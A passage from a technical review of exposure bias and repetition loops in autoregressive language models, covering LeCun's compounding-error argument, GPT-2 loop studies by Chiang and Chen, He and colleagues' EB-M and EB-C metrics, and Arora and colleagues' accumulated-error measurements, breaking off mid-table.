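
Here k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. If key tokens have an error rate of 1% and the other tokens have none, a text of 1,000 tokens with 90 key tokens has a 40% chance of being correct. LeCun's formula gives about 0.004%.

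But if key tokens are a fixed share of the text, the probability still decays exponentially with length. At 10,000 tokens, there would be 900 key tokens and a probability of about 0.01%. The decay changes form only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If it grew with the square root of the length, there would be about 285 key tokens and a probability of 6%. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize this slower growth, and describe their framework as a synthesis that nobody has yet fitted to a single benchmark.

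The other reply is that models can recover. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice it and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. Miranda proposes testing this with a two-state statistical model, in which a text is either on course or off course and an off-course text has some chance of returning at each step. If 1% of on-course steps take a text off course and 10% of off-course steps bring it back, a long text is on course about 91% of the time. Under LeCun's assumptions that share would approach zero. Testing is needed to show which version fits real systems, and Miranda's post reports no results.

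Another commenter in the same discussion restates LeCun's worry in terms of KL divergence. If a model differs from human writers by even a small amount per token, the difference adds up, and the model's long texts become exponentially improbable as human writing. A reply in the discussion is that a model only needs to make sensible choices at each point, not reproduce the exact distribution of human texts. This is fair, because a model that uses "big" slightly more often than people do, and "large" slightly less, would over many pages become easy to tell from human writers, yet every page could still be good. Likewise, the Hellinger results guarantee good text when the distance is small, but a large distance does not prove that the text is bad.

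But dependence between errors does not necessarily help the model. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks that repeat one operation many times: shifting letters along the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. They counted an answer as correct only if every position was right.

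If errors occurred independently at a constant rate, accuracy would fall exponentially with length. Instead, on all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed high for short answers and then fell faster than exponentially, at lengths from 7 to 344 steps. Hou and colleagues infer that earlier errors raise the risk of later ones. Their data fit this explanation, but longer answers also came with longer questions, so each step may have been harder from the start.

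### Greedy decoding follows a different policy

The KL identity and the Hellinger results concern text generated by ancestral sampling. Greedy decoding is a different policy in the imitation-learning sense, and even if the model fit the distribution of human text perfectly, greedy prefixes would not follow that distribution.

Suppose people write A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 at every position, and a model has learned these probabilities exactly. Ancestral sampling from this model matches the distribution of human text. Greedy decoding repeats A forever, even though the model's predictions contain no error. A person would write 100 As in a row about once in 10²² attempts. Top-k and nucleus sampling also change the probabilities used to generate text, though less drastically.

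The quadratic bound covers greedy decoding only if the expert is an oracle that also always picks its most probable token. The error rate ε must then be measured on prefixes that this greedy oracle would write, whereas teacher forcing trains on ordinary human text. A low error rate on human text therefore does not bound the errors of greedy decoding. The loops that Chiang and Chen found in GPT-2 came from greedy decoding, so these theorems neither predict nor rule them out.

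## Inspecting GPT-2 just before it starts to loop

The theorems on accumulated error do not explain greedy loops, so researchers have had to examine the loops directly. Chiang and Chen searched GPT-2 for their two necessary conditions: mistakes in the text before the failure, and an internal state unlike those the model computed in training.

Chiang and Chen took human-written passages of more than 512 tokens from the part of WebText that OpenAI had released. They gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each and had it generate the rest. Under greedy decoding, 93% of the texts looped, compared with fewer than 1% under ancestral, top-k or nucleus sampling. They don't name the size of the model, but their plots stop at layer 11, which would fit the smallest GPT-2, a 12-layer model.

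A short program found the loops by checking whether the last λ (lambda) tokens were identical to the λ tokens before them. If they were, it searched for ρ, the position where the repeated span first appeared. The model starts to repeat itself λ tokens later, at ρ + λ. For example, if a 12-token sentence first appears at position 100 and then repeats endlessly, ρ is 100 and the repetition begins at 112. The difference between ρ and ρ + λ affects how much the experiments prove.

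### Was the text already going wrong?

For the first condition, Chiang and Chen drew 50 pairs of passages at random. Each pair consisted of GPT-2's greedy continuation, cut off just before ρ, and the human continuation of the same prompt, cut to the same length. They compared the passages blind and identified the machine text in 78% of the pairs. It was often less informative than the human text or less relevant to the prompt. When they extended the passages to include the first pass through the looping span, they identified it in 92% of the pairs.

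Guessing would give 50%, and the chance of guessing 39 or more of 50 pairs correctly is below one in 10,000. But if a judge recognises some pairs and guesses the others, a score of 78% means recognising only 56% of them and seeing no flaw in the text before the loop in the other 44%. The judges were the researchers who had proposed the hypothesis. They did not use crowdworkers because they thought the task needed too much care, and they did not report how often two judges agreed.

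Their second check was an automatic estimate of how probable each passage would be as human writing. They used RoBERTa-Large, a model trained to restore missing words from the text on both sides, because another left-to-right model might have assigned higher probabilities to text written by a model of its own kind. They hid 15% of the tokens in a passage at random and recorded the log-probability that RoBERTa gave to the hidden tokens. They did this ten times for each passage and averaged the results by position.

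Machine text scored below human text from the point where the prompt ended. The greedy text's score dropped sharply at first and recovered after a few tokens. The recovery does not necessarily mean that the writing improved, because when a text repeats itself, RoBERTa can restore a hidden word by copying it from an earlier or later repetition.

The early drop supports the first condition. But sampled text also scored below human text and almost never looped, so slightly unnatural writing after the prompt is not enough to start a loop.

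Greedy text could also look unnatural because of the decoding method itself, as it would even with a perfect model, and much of what the judges noticed was bland, uninformative writing. Greedy text that did not loop would have been a useful control. If it looked just as unnatural, the flaws before ρ could not explain why the other texts looped. Only about 7% of the greedy texts did not loop, or three or four in a sample of 50, and Chiang and Chen did not examine them separately.

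### Counting nearby human states

The second condition concerns GPT-2's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at each token. Chiang and Chen measured how unfamiliar a state was by counting the human-text states close to it:

1. They ran a large set of human passages through GPT-2 and stored the hidden states.
2. For each state in a generated text, they selected the stored states from the same layer and from positions at most five tokens away. States from nearby positions tend to cluster together, so a wider comparison would have mixed unlike things.
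3. They counted how many of the selected states lay within a distance of 1024. A low count meant an unfamiliar state.

With 2,500 stored passages and 11 positions from each, a generated state can have up to 27,500 neighbours. In layer 7, whose results are plotted in the main text, the average neighbour counts stay at around 100 or below, even for human text.

To check the measure, Chiang and Chen also shuffled the words of human passages and ran these through GPT-2. The shuffled text makes no sense, so it should have few neighbours. It did at every position, but only in layers 5 to 9 with the radius of 1024. Results for radii from 32 to 512 were unstable, which they attribute to the states being spread thinly in a space with so many dimensions. The measure is therefore coarse and tuned to detect gross nonsense.

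The count fell quickly as the text grew longer under greedy decoding, but stayed only slightly below the count for human text under the sampling rules. Chiang and Chen infer that exposure bias is less likely to be the cause of any failures under sampling. On this evidence, the drift and incoherence of sampled text need another explanation.

Most texts were already looping at the later positions, so the fall under greedy decoding does not show what started the loops. Chiang and Chen therefore aligned 1,000 passages at ρ + λ, where the repetition begins. At each position they subtracted the count for the human continuation from the count for the generated one. They did this twice, once with stored states from GPT-2's training text and once with states from WebText passages held out of training.

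| Position relative to the start of repetition | Compared with training text | Compared with held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 tokens before | Slow decline | Slow decline |
| About 10 tokens before | Below the human count | Below the human count |
| After that | Rises steeply above the human count | Keeps falling |
| Well into the loop | Below the human count | Below the human count |

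Chiang and Chen interpret the split as a failure to generalise. They think GPT-2 has written something unnatural, as the low count against held-out text indicates, but encodes it as if it were familiar training text.

The timing is a weakness in this argument. The mistake should come before ρ, but the position ten tokens before ρ + λ will often fall inside the first pass through the looping span, since many loops repeat a whole sentence. In the 12-token example above, it is position 102, two tokens after ρ. The measurement therefore shows only that something changes before the model begins to repeat itself.

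The direction of the split also fits the exposure bias hypothesis poorly. Exposure bias requires a state unseen in training, yet just before repetition the generated states had more neighbours in the training text than ordinary human writing did. One possible reason is that greedy decoding reproduces training text. *Infini-gram* (2024) compared text from Llama-2 70B, a much larger model than GPT-2, with a huge corpus, and measured the length of the runs of preceding tokens that also occurred there. These runs were longer for greedy text than for human text, and nucleus sampling came closest to the human pattern. According to the paper, greedy decoding could lead to excessive memorisation.

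But memorisation does not explain the split very well either. Common phrases should occur in held-out text too, and a sample of 2,500 passages from a corpus of about 8 million documents would contain few rare memorised ones. GPT-2 also underfits WebText, so there is little reason to expect its states for training text to be distinctive. The split may be real, but it would need to be repeated with other samples of training text before it could support strong conclusions.

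### What keeps a loop going

Chiang and Chen then examined why GPT-2 doesn't leave a loop. They collected the looping spans, rearranged each one to begin at the start of a sentence, and used it as a prompt. As controls, they used the first and last sentences of human-written articles. They used ROUGE-L to measure how closely GPT-2 copied its prompt. ROUGE-L ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. In a second experiment, the prompt was five sentences from an unrelated article, followed by the looping span or control sentence one, two or three times.

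| Prompt | Alone | Once, after unrelated text | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping spans | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| First sentences of articles | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Last sentences of articles | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

GPT-2 copied the looping spans far more than the ordinary sentences, partly because the selection included only spans it had already looped on. The ordinary sentences are better evidence because people wrote every word of them, and GPT-2 still copied them more each time they recurred. Scores for first sentences given three times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.44, almost as large as the average. That would fit a mixture of sentences copied nearly in full and sentences hardly copied at all.

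So a loop can continue even when no word in the prefix came from the model. Exposure bias could still help explain why it persists, because repetitive prefixes are very rare in human writing. *Learning to Break the Loop* found that only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, repeat the one before.

*Learning to Break the Loop* also measured the effect token by token. It repeated 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens up to 100 times each. A 16-layer Transformer, similar in size to the 762-million-parameter GPT-2, then computed each token's probability. In the second copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off.

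Sentences that were more probable at the start gained probability faster when repeated and reached higher levels. Greedy decoding writes highly probable sentences, which repetition strengthens most, and this helps explain why it is so prone to loops.

Other models show similar effects. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repeats made a sentence much more probable in every model tested, across a range of sizes. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found the same pattern in two models that listen and speak at the same time. Inserting the word "purple" into a conversation that had not contained it made the models say it more often over the next 20 seconds, and more insertions led to more repeats.

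Training data can change this behaviour. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) trained one model on text without repetition. Under greedy decoding, that model still reused earlier sentences, but it did not get stuck in loops or show the self-reinforcing effect, as models trained on the original data did. All the models were trained with teacher forcing, so teacher forcing alone cannot be sufficient to produce self-reinforcement.

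#### Where the model looks during a loop

Other researchers have traced the effect to the model's attention to earlier tokens. Mahaut and Franzon compared loops that followed natural text with loops prompted by bare repetition. They estimated how much each attention head favoured the next token of the loop over the likeliest alternative. After natural text, nearly all the heads favoured the loop a little, and none strongly favoured leaving it. After bare repetition, most heads were neutral, but a few favoured leaving the loop, and these grew in number and strength with each cycle. A loop that begins in ordinary writing therefore seems to have no single component that a researcher could switch off to stop it.

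*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines loops in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In normal writing, such a model's attention is V-shaped, concentrated on the very first tokens and the most recent ones. When the recent text consists of repeats, the model attends mostly to those repeats, and its confidence in the next repeat rises. Duan and colleagues also found that its hidden states converge. The cosine similarity between the states for the same token in successive cycles approached 1, meaning that they pointed in nearly the same direction.

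In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervened in loops rather than only observing them. A Transformer normally stores the results it has computed for earlier tokens in a cache and uses them to compute each new token. Their program detects sustained repetition and deletes the repeated stretch from the cache, while keeping the opening of the text and a small sample of the older context. On prompts designed to cause loops, under greedy decoding, it cut the share of looping texts by more than 90 percentage points.

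This is strong evidence that the model's own repeated text keeps it looping, because the same network continued without looping once it could no longer attend to that text. But the deletion also removes some of the other context, so the repeats may not account for the whole effect. Since the program acts only after repetition has started, the result is not evidence about how the loop began.

### How loops begin in later models

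Newer work on how loops begin has moved from GPT-2 to larger models. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and found where each looping text began to repeat. They replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's two most probable candidates and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under nucleus sampling.

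The greedy results are more informative because greedy decoding always produces the same text unless someone changes it. Under sampling, some loops would have disappeared if the researchers had sampled again, and they report no control for this. So in about 60% of the greedy cases, the model could continue its own text without looping if it took a slightly different path. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of exposure bias, in which early mistakes have already spoiled the model's predictions by the time the loop starts. It fits better with the view that the model's probabilities are still usable but greedy decoding only ever picks the most likely token. In the other 40%, the prefix could still have damaged the model's predictions.

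Duan and colleagues found warning signs much earlier than Chiang and Chen did. They wrote 700 problems intended to provoke loops, such as long division to many decimal places and logic puzzles that need careful bookkeeping. Open reasoning models got stuck repeating digits on 9% to 30% of the problems and whole statements on 4% to 45%. Models without reasoning training repeated whole statements on fewer than 3%. Leading commercial models from 2025 did better but still looped on some problems. Claude Opus 4.1 did so on 5% to 7% of them, depending on whether it reasoned first.

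To see what preceded a loop of statements, Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer states over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 groups. Before a model began to repeat itself word for word, its sentences cycled through the same few groups while their wording still differed. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which open a new attempt, became unusually frequent just before the repetition, and the model attended unusually strongly to earlier instances of them.

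A simple classifier, trained to tell looping states from normal ones, can give early warning of a loop. It scored each sentence and raised an alarm when the scores stayed high. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of the loops in advance, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of the texts that never looped, so many texts show similar signs and recover.

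Duan and colleagues attribute the onset to an impasse in which the model cannot solve the problem, does not stop, and tries again. Pipis and colleagues report similar evidence. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model looped on 51% of the hardest competition problems in their set and on 13% of the easiest. They also examined one loop closely. From a prefix that a larger model had continued without looping, the small model looped in all five greedy attempts. When they sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7, 34 of the large model's contained a key insight into the problem, compared with one of the small model's.

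In such cases the text does go wrong before the loop, as the first condition requires, but the cause may be the difficulty of the problem rather than the prefix. Duan and colleagues also limit their findings to arithmetic and recursive reasoning, mostly in DeepSeek and Qwen models. GPT-2's loops began in ordinary web prose, where there was usually no problem to solve.

### From co-occurrence to cause

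Results from GPT-2 may not carry over to other models. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested 17 models by starting from two random tokens and repeatedly taking the most probable next token, with only the last two tokens as context. In all four sizes of Pythia, between 37% and 80% of the starts ended in a single token repeating forever. In three sizes of GPT-Neo, another family of Transformers trained on the same corpus, at most 5% did. This repetition is much simpler than GPT-2's looping sentences, and in most of the models tested it disappeared once the context grew to 16 tokens.

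Chiang and Chen say in their introduction that exposure bias is likely to occur together with repetitive loops. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that text degeneration is "likely to be partly caused by exposure bias". Their experiments support the first claim better than the second, because every text they studied came from a GPT-2 trained on human prefixes, and they had no version trained on anything else for comparison. A model trained on its own output might write equally bland greedy text, pass through equally unfamiliar states and loop just as often.

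## Swapping the model's own prefix for a human one

Chiang and Chen studied GPT-2's output without changing its prefixes, so they could not tell whether the model's own text had caused its errors. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Neural Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced an experiment that replaces the model's own text with human text. A revised version with longer prefixes followed in 2021.

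Their main model was not GPT-2 but a 16-layer Transformer-XL, a Transformer that can reuse stored results from earlier text. They also trained a three-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Both learned from Wikitext-103 by teacher forcing and reached perplexities of 27.81 and 34.80, respectively, on held-out text. The main runs used ancestral sampling because top-k sampling produces better prefixes, which might hide the problem.

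Before measuring anything, He and colleagues compared samples by eye. They took the first 20 tokens of a Wikipedia article about Frank Headlam, an air force officer, and added 100 more, either from the real article or written by the model. After the real text, the Transformer described Headlam's promotion to squadron leader, and after its own text it described him as a flying instructor in "Moth City". The researchers saw no noticeable difference in quality. The model still wrote a grammatical sentence about Headlam after 120 tokens of human text in shuffled order. After 120 random words, it wrote that a politician had died "of mild cancer of the left foot", which is nonsense but recognisably English.

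These samples suggested that the model could recover from a bad prefix, but a reader can't detect a difference of a few percent by eye, so He and colleagues defined two ratios, EB-M and EB-C.

### EB-M compares the continuations

EB-M measures how much better the model's writing gets after human prefixes:

1. Take a 20-token prompt from a human text.
2. Extend it by a prefix of 20 to 100 tokens, which is either the true continuation or the model's own.
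3. Let the model write 20 more tokens, and score only those.

EB-M = score after human prefixes / score after model prefixes

A value of 1.05 would mean that human prefixes raise the score by 5%. The M stands for "marginal" because the score depends only on the last 20 tokens, not on whether they fit what came before.

Several scores can go into the ratio. BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in a generated text also occur in reference texts. Backward BLEU reverses the roles, so it measures how much of the human phrasing the model's output covers, and it falls if the output lacks variety. He and colleagues also used METEOR and NIST, two other measures of overlap with references, and the entropy of the word sequences, which also measures variety. Each run compared 10,000 generated texts with 10,000 human ones. To have enough unseen human text, they trained the models on only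 half of Wikitext-103.

As He and colleagues point out, EB-M has a built-in flaw because only the first of the 20 scored tokens follows a purely human prefix. They kept the continuations short to limit the problem.

### EB-C compares the errors on the next token

EB-C avoids that flaw by looking at a single token. It needs a measure of the gap between the true next-token distribution P and the model's distribution Q, and He and colleagues used two. Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability over the whole vocabulary and halves the sum:

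TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

It equals the share of probability that the model would have to move to match the truth. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, R = ½(P + Q), using the KL divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)

Suppose the true probabilities after "I took a" are 0.5 for "walk", 0.3 for "long" and 0.2 for "break", and the model gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The total variation is ½(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.022 in natural logarithms.

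Averaging such a distance over many prefixes gives the model's expected error, and EB-C is a ratio of two of these averages:

EB-C = error after model prefixes / error after human prefixes

EB-C inverts the ratio used in EB-M because it compares errors. For both measures, a value above 1 means the model does worse on its own text. The two-letter toy model from the theoretical argument has an EB-C of 1.8.

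Nobody knows the true probability of every possible next word in human writing, so He and colleagues built an artificial setting in which a model's probabilities count as the true ones. This model, the oracle, was the 16-layer Transformer-XL, this time trained on all of Wikitext-103. They sampled a new training set of about the same size from the oracle and trained a 4-layer Transformer-XL on it. The small model had a perplexity of 84 on real Wikipedia text, against 24 for the oracle, so there was still plenty of error to measure. The "human" prefixes in this setting are texts sampled from the oracle.

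### The measurements

| Ratio, by prefix length | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| EB-M, backward BLEU | 1.002 | 1.005 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| EB-C, total variation | 1.005 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| EB-M, BLEU, shuffled human prefix | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon, shuffled prefix | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

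EB-M stayed between 0.998 and 1.010 for the Transformer and between 0.999 and 1.006 for the LSTM across all the scores. EB-C peaked at 1.027, for prefixes of 30 tokens. He and colleagues conclude that the model's own prefixes worsen its performance by 1% or 2% at most and that the effect does not grow with prefix length.

The raw errors are more informative than the ratios. The small model's total variation distance from the oracle was between 0.293 and 0.312 after "human" prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, and between 0.294 and 0.313 after its own. The model therefore misplaced about 30% of the probability even after "human" prefixes, and continuing its own text added at most 0.3 percentage points. The exposure bias hypothesis requires accurate predictions after human prefixes, which the small model did not make.

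One row in the table, backward BLEU, does rise, from 1.002 to 1.010. The values varied by only 0.002 to 0.004 between runs, so the increase is probably real. If it continued at the same pace, the ratio would reach about 1.05 after 500 tokens, but the experiment stopped at 100. The 2019 version also reported that EB-C rose slowly with length for two LSTMs, though the average was only 1.01 or 1.02.

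#### Human judges

BLEU and similar scores can disagree with human judgement, so He and colleagues also paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 20-token continuations from 0 to 5. There were 250 continuations for each combination of prefix type and length, and five people rated each one. The raters judged quality before they saw the prefix, so that errors in the prefix would not influence them, and then judged how well the continuation fitted the prefix.

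| Prefix length | Quality, human prefix | Quality, model prefix | Consistency, human prefix | Consistency, model prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

The quality gap was 0.02 to 0.04 points, too small to distinguish from zero because it varied by about 0.08 between groups of raters. A true gap of 0.1 would also fit the data. The consistency gap was larger, at 0.11 to 0.13 points. He and colleagues expected this, because it is harder to write a consistent continuation of a muddled prefix. Neither gap grew with length. With top-k sampling at k = 40, the consistency gap shrank to between 0 and 0.06, while the quality gap was 0.06 to 0.11.

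The 2019 version contains another human test, which the published paper dropped. People saw a prefix and the model's five most probable next words, and picked the one they thought most likely, or none. Their choice differed from the model's top choice 73.5% of the time after human prefixes of 20 tokens and 75.2% of the time after model prefixes, a ratio of 1.022. This agrees with the result from the artificial setting, with people's choices as the standard. But picking one of the five words at random would give 80% disagreement, so the test had little room to show a difference.

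### Damaged prefixes and self-recovery

A ratio close to 1 could mean that model prefixes do no harm or that the ratio isn't sensitive to harm. To find out which, He and colleagues deliberately damaged the human prefixes, either by shuffling the words or by replacing a share of the tokens with random ones. Shuffling raised EB-M to between 1.059 and 1.112, and replacing 30% of the tokens raised it to about 1.10. EB-C rose far more, with shuffling almost doubling the error. Both ratios are therefore sensitive to bad prefixes, and He and colleagues infer that the model's own prefixes remain within its "comfort zone".

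They then tested whether the harm lasts. They gave the model a damaged prefix, let it write some tokens freely (the gap), and scored only what came after the gap. If errors compounded, the ratio should have grown with the length of the gap. Instead, it fell for both kinds of damage, under both EB-M and EB-C. They hypothesize that model prefixes do some harm, but that the model's ability to recover, which they call self-recovery, keeps the harm from building up.

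He et al. saw the same thing in an informal translation test. They trained a Transformer to translate German into English and forced its first three output tokens to be random. Given a German sentence about becoming afraid of technology, it wrote "i got a little scared of technology" right after the random tokens. The model could start again because the German sentence was still intact. He et al. say exposure bias might still be serious in translation.

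Self-recovery is a weaker property than its name suggests. EB-M does not check whether a continuation fits its prefix, so a model that abandons a ruined passage and starts on something else is not penalized. The continuation may also fail to make sense, as in the politician's foot example.

Random damage also differs from a repetitive loop. Shuffled words give a model no clear pattern to continue, and they move further back in the context with each new token. In a loop, each copy makes the next one more probable. A model could therefore recover from every prefix that He and colleagues damaged and still be unable to leave a loop.

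### A model that did better on its own text

EB-C can also be used to compare training methods. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to fool a second network, which learns to tell the generator's output from real data. The generator in a text GAN can train on its own output, without teacher forcing. Avoiding exposure bias was a main motivation for building text GANs.

He and colleagues compared two text GANs, RankGAN and ScratchGAN, with ordinary likelihood training. The oracle was a one-layer LSTM with 512 hidden units, trained on news text, and the models they tested were LSTMs with 32 hidden units. Both GANs had a lower EB-C than the model trained with the likelihood loss. RankGAN's was still slightly above 1, probably because it starts with likelihood training. ScratchGAN's was mostly below 1, which means it usually predicted better after its own prefixes than after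 the oracle's.

ScratchGAN's creators nevertheless acknowledge that it writes worse than a model trained with the likelihood loss. A low EB-C doesn't guarantee good text, because the ratio would be below 1 for any model that writes a few kinds of text, predicts those fairly well, and does badly on everything else. The experiment shows that the training method can change how well a model does with its own prefixes relative to human ones. But it gives no reason to expect that this change alone would improve the writing, and the GANs' training changed the loss as well as the prefixes.

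### Can the test fail?

A useful test of exposure bias should give a good result only for models that don't have it. He and colleagues concede that a very bad model would pass their test. A unigram model, for example, draws each word according to how common it is and ignores the prefix. Its continuations would be the same gibberish after either kind of prefix, so its EB-M would be 1. In general, the less a model uses its context, the closer its EB-M will be to 1.

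EB-M is also insensitive. It shows a loss of only 6% when all the words of a 20-token prefix are shuffled, and 11% even at 100 tokens. Shuffling does far more damage than a language model normally does to its own text, so milder damage can have only a small effect on the metric. The measurements for undamaged model prefixes varied by up to 0.006 between runs, which is 5% to 10% of the effect of shuffling at the shorter lengths.

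The objection is weaker against EB-C. When error was measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, model prefixes increased it by only 1% to 3% as much as shuffling did. This is the study's strongest evidence that the mismatch does little harm.

But EB-C relies on an artificial ground truth, supplied by an oracle model. The oracle and the small model were both Transformer-XLs, and the oracle was itself trained with teacher forcing. After a strange prefix, the two may go wrong in similar ways, and their agreement would count as accuracy under EB-C. A human writer could continue the same prefix quite differently.

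Another limit is that the longest context was 120 tokens, including the prompt, whereas Chiang and Chen generated texts up to several hundred tokens long. In the theoretical worst case, the damage grows with the square of the length, and damage of that kind might barely show at 100 tokens. Arora and colleagues measured GPT-2's errors directly and concluded that they do accumulate.

For the question of loops, the most important gap is that He and colleagues did not test greedy decoding in open-ended writing. Almost all the loops that Chiang and Chen found in GPT-2 came from greedy decoding, and a small mismatch under sampling is a poor guide to the mismatch under greedy decoding. Scoring 20 tokens at a time would also miss most loops, because a continuation that repeated a long sentence from the prefix would look like good English to a rater who had not yet seen the prefix.

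The study therefore considerably weakens the version of the hypothesis in which a model sampling from its full distribution gets steadily worse over its first hundred or so tokens because it is conditioning on its own output. It doesn't show what happens in longer texts or under greedy decoding.

### Later uses and the single-reference trap

He and colleagues warned against scoring each continuation against the one text that really followed. In their example, a chatbot is asked what it did yesterday, and the reference answer is "I watched a movie". The model's own answer, "I went to school", is just as good but scores badly. Given the human prefix "I watched", the model has a good chance of guessing the rest, but this improvement comes from the prefix revealing part of the answer and has nothing to do with exposure bias. EB-M avoids the problem by comparing texts with thousands of unrelated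 human passages, and EB-C avoids it by using the oracle to determine what should follow the prefix the model actually wrote.

The trap matters for *Interpolation versus Self-Recovery*, by Wierzbicki and Zhu, which reuses the method most directly. It studies kNN-LM, which combines a language model with a store of past contexts. At each step, kNN-LM finds the stored contexts most similar to the current one and mixes the probabilities of the tokens that followed them with the model's own. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang et al. (2023) had found that the retrieved probabilities become uncertain faster than the model's own as a generated text gets longer. They took this as a sign that retrieval suffers from exposure bias.

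Wierzbicki and Zhu tested this on a small GPT-2 adapted to Wikitext-103, on Transformer-XL and on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They used nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 and scored the continuations with BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meaning of two texts.

| Model | EB-M, 20-token prefix | EB-M, 100-token prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.095 | 1.134 |
| GPT-2 with retrieval | 1.090 | 1.133 |
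| Transformer-XL | 1.079 | 1.116 |
| Llama 3 | 1.138 | 1.199 |
| Llama 3 with retrieval, weight 0.1 | 1.145 | 1.211 |
| Llama 3 with retrieval, weight 0.3 | 1.163 | 1.306 |

Retrieval made little difference except in the last row, where its weight was set purely to minimise perplexity. The comparison is reasonably fair if used only to judge the effect of retrieval, because the models with and without it were tested in the same way.

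The general level of the ratios is harder to interpret. The ratios are far above those of He and colleagues and rise with length, which could reflect either exposure bias or the scoring method. Wierzbicki and Zhu scored every continuation against the single true one. A longer human prefix reveals more about the passage, such as its names and subject, while a longer model prefix moves further from it, so even a perfect writer would have an EB-M above 1 that grew with length. The same objection applies to their finding that no model recovers consistently from a damaged prefix, because the longer a model writes freely after the damage, the further it strays from one particular passage, however well it writes. They also replaced the oracle in EB-C with the true next token and ran each evaluation only once.

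Studies of other kinds of model face a similar difficulty. *MemDLM* (2026) studies masked diffusion models, which start with the whole response hidden and reveal it over many steps. It reports the ratio of the model's loss when the visible tokens are its own to its loss when they come from the reference response, and this ratio rises steeply as generation proceeds. If the loss still measures how well the model predicts the reference, part of that rise could come from good answers with different wording. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found that every quality measure dropped considerably when a model that cleans up noisy recordings had to continue its own audio tokens instead of the correct ones. Here the recording largely determines the right answer, so a wrong token is more clearly an error, although the correct tokens still give the model a hint.

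Wierzbicki and Zhu ran one test under greedy decoding that needs no reference text. They measured how often pairs of words recurred within each 20-token continuation, and divided the result after human prefixes by the result after model prefixes. The ratio was roughly 0.7 to 1.0 for GPT-2, 0.3 to 0.5 for Transformer-XL and 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3, so the models mostly repeated themselves less after human text, as the exposure bias hypothesis predicts. But greedy model prefixes of up to 100 tokens may well contain loops already, and a model that continues a loop will repeat itself regardless of what caused the loop. Twenty tokens after a human prefix may also be too few for a new loop to form.

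## Measuring how fast GPT-2's errors accumulate

In 2022, Arora and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, write continuations of up to 512 tokens under six decoding rules. Their experiment covered longer texts and greedy decoding in open-ended writing, neither of which He and colleagues had tested.

They cut the training portion of Wikitext-103 into 512-token passages and used the first 50 tokens of 20,000 passages as prompts. Their oracle was another GPT-2, fine-tuned (trained further) on Wikitext-103.

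### Accumulated and excess error

At every position, Arora and colleagues calculate the KL divergence from the oracle's next-token distribution to GPT-2's. This divergence depends on the prefix and not on the token GPT-2 then picks, so a badly chosen token does not affect the divergence at its own position. It adds to the measured error only if it makes GPT-2's later predictions worse.

The accumulated error R(l) is the sum of these divergences over the first l tokens of text that GPT-2 wrote itself. For comparison, ε(l) is the average divergence per token after human prefixes, since they treat Wikipedia text as if the oracle had written it. The excess error is the percentage by which the accumulated error exceeds the total that human prefixes would give:

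excess error = [R(l) − l × ε(l)] / [l × ε(l)] × 100%

Suppose the divergence averages 0.10 per token after human prefixes, for a total of 20 over 200 tokens. If the total over the same length of GPT-2's own text is 26, the excess error is 30%. The excess would be zero if GPT-2's own prefixes did not increase the divergence.

Arora and colleagues also plot R(l)/ε(l), which equals l(1 + excess). If the excess is zero, the ratio is l. The quadratic bound from imitation learning allows a ratio of up to l², but that bound assumes costs between 0 and 1, and KL divergence has no upper limit.

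### What GPT-2's continuations showed

| Decoding rule | Excess error | Four-token sequences that repeat earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
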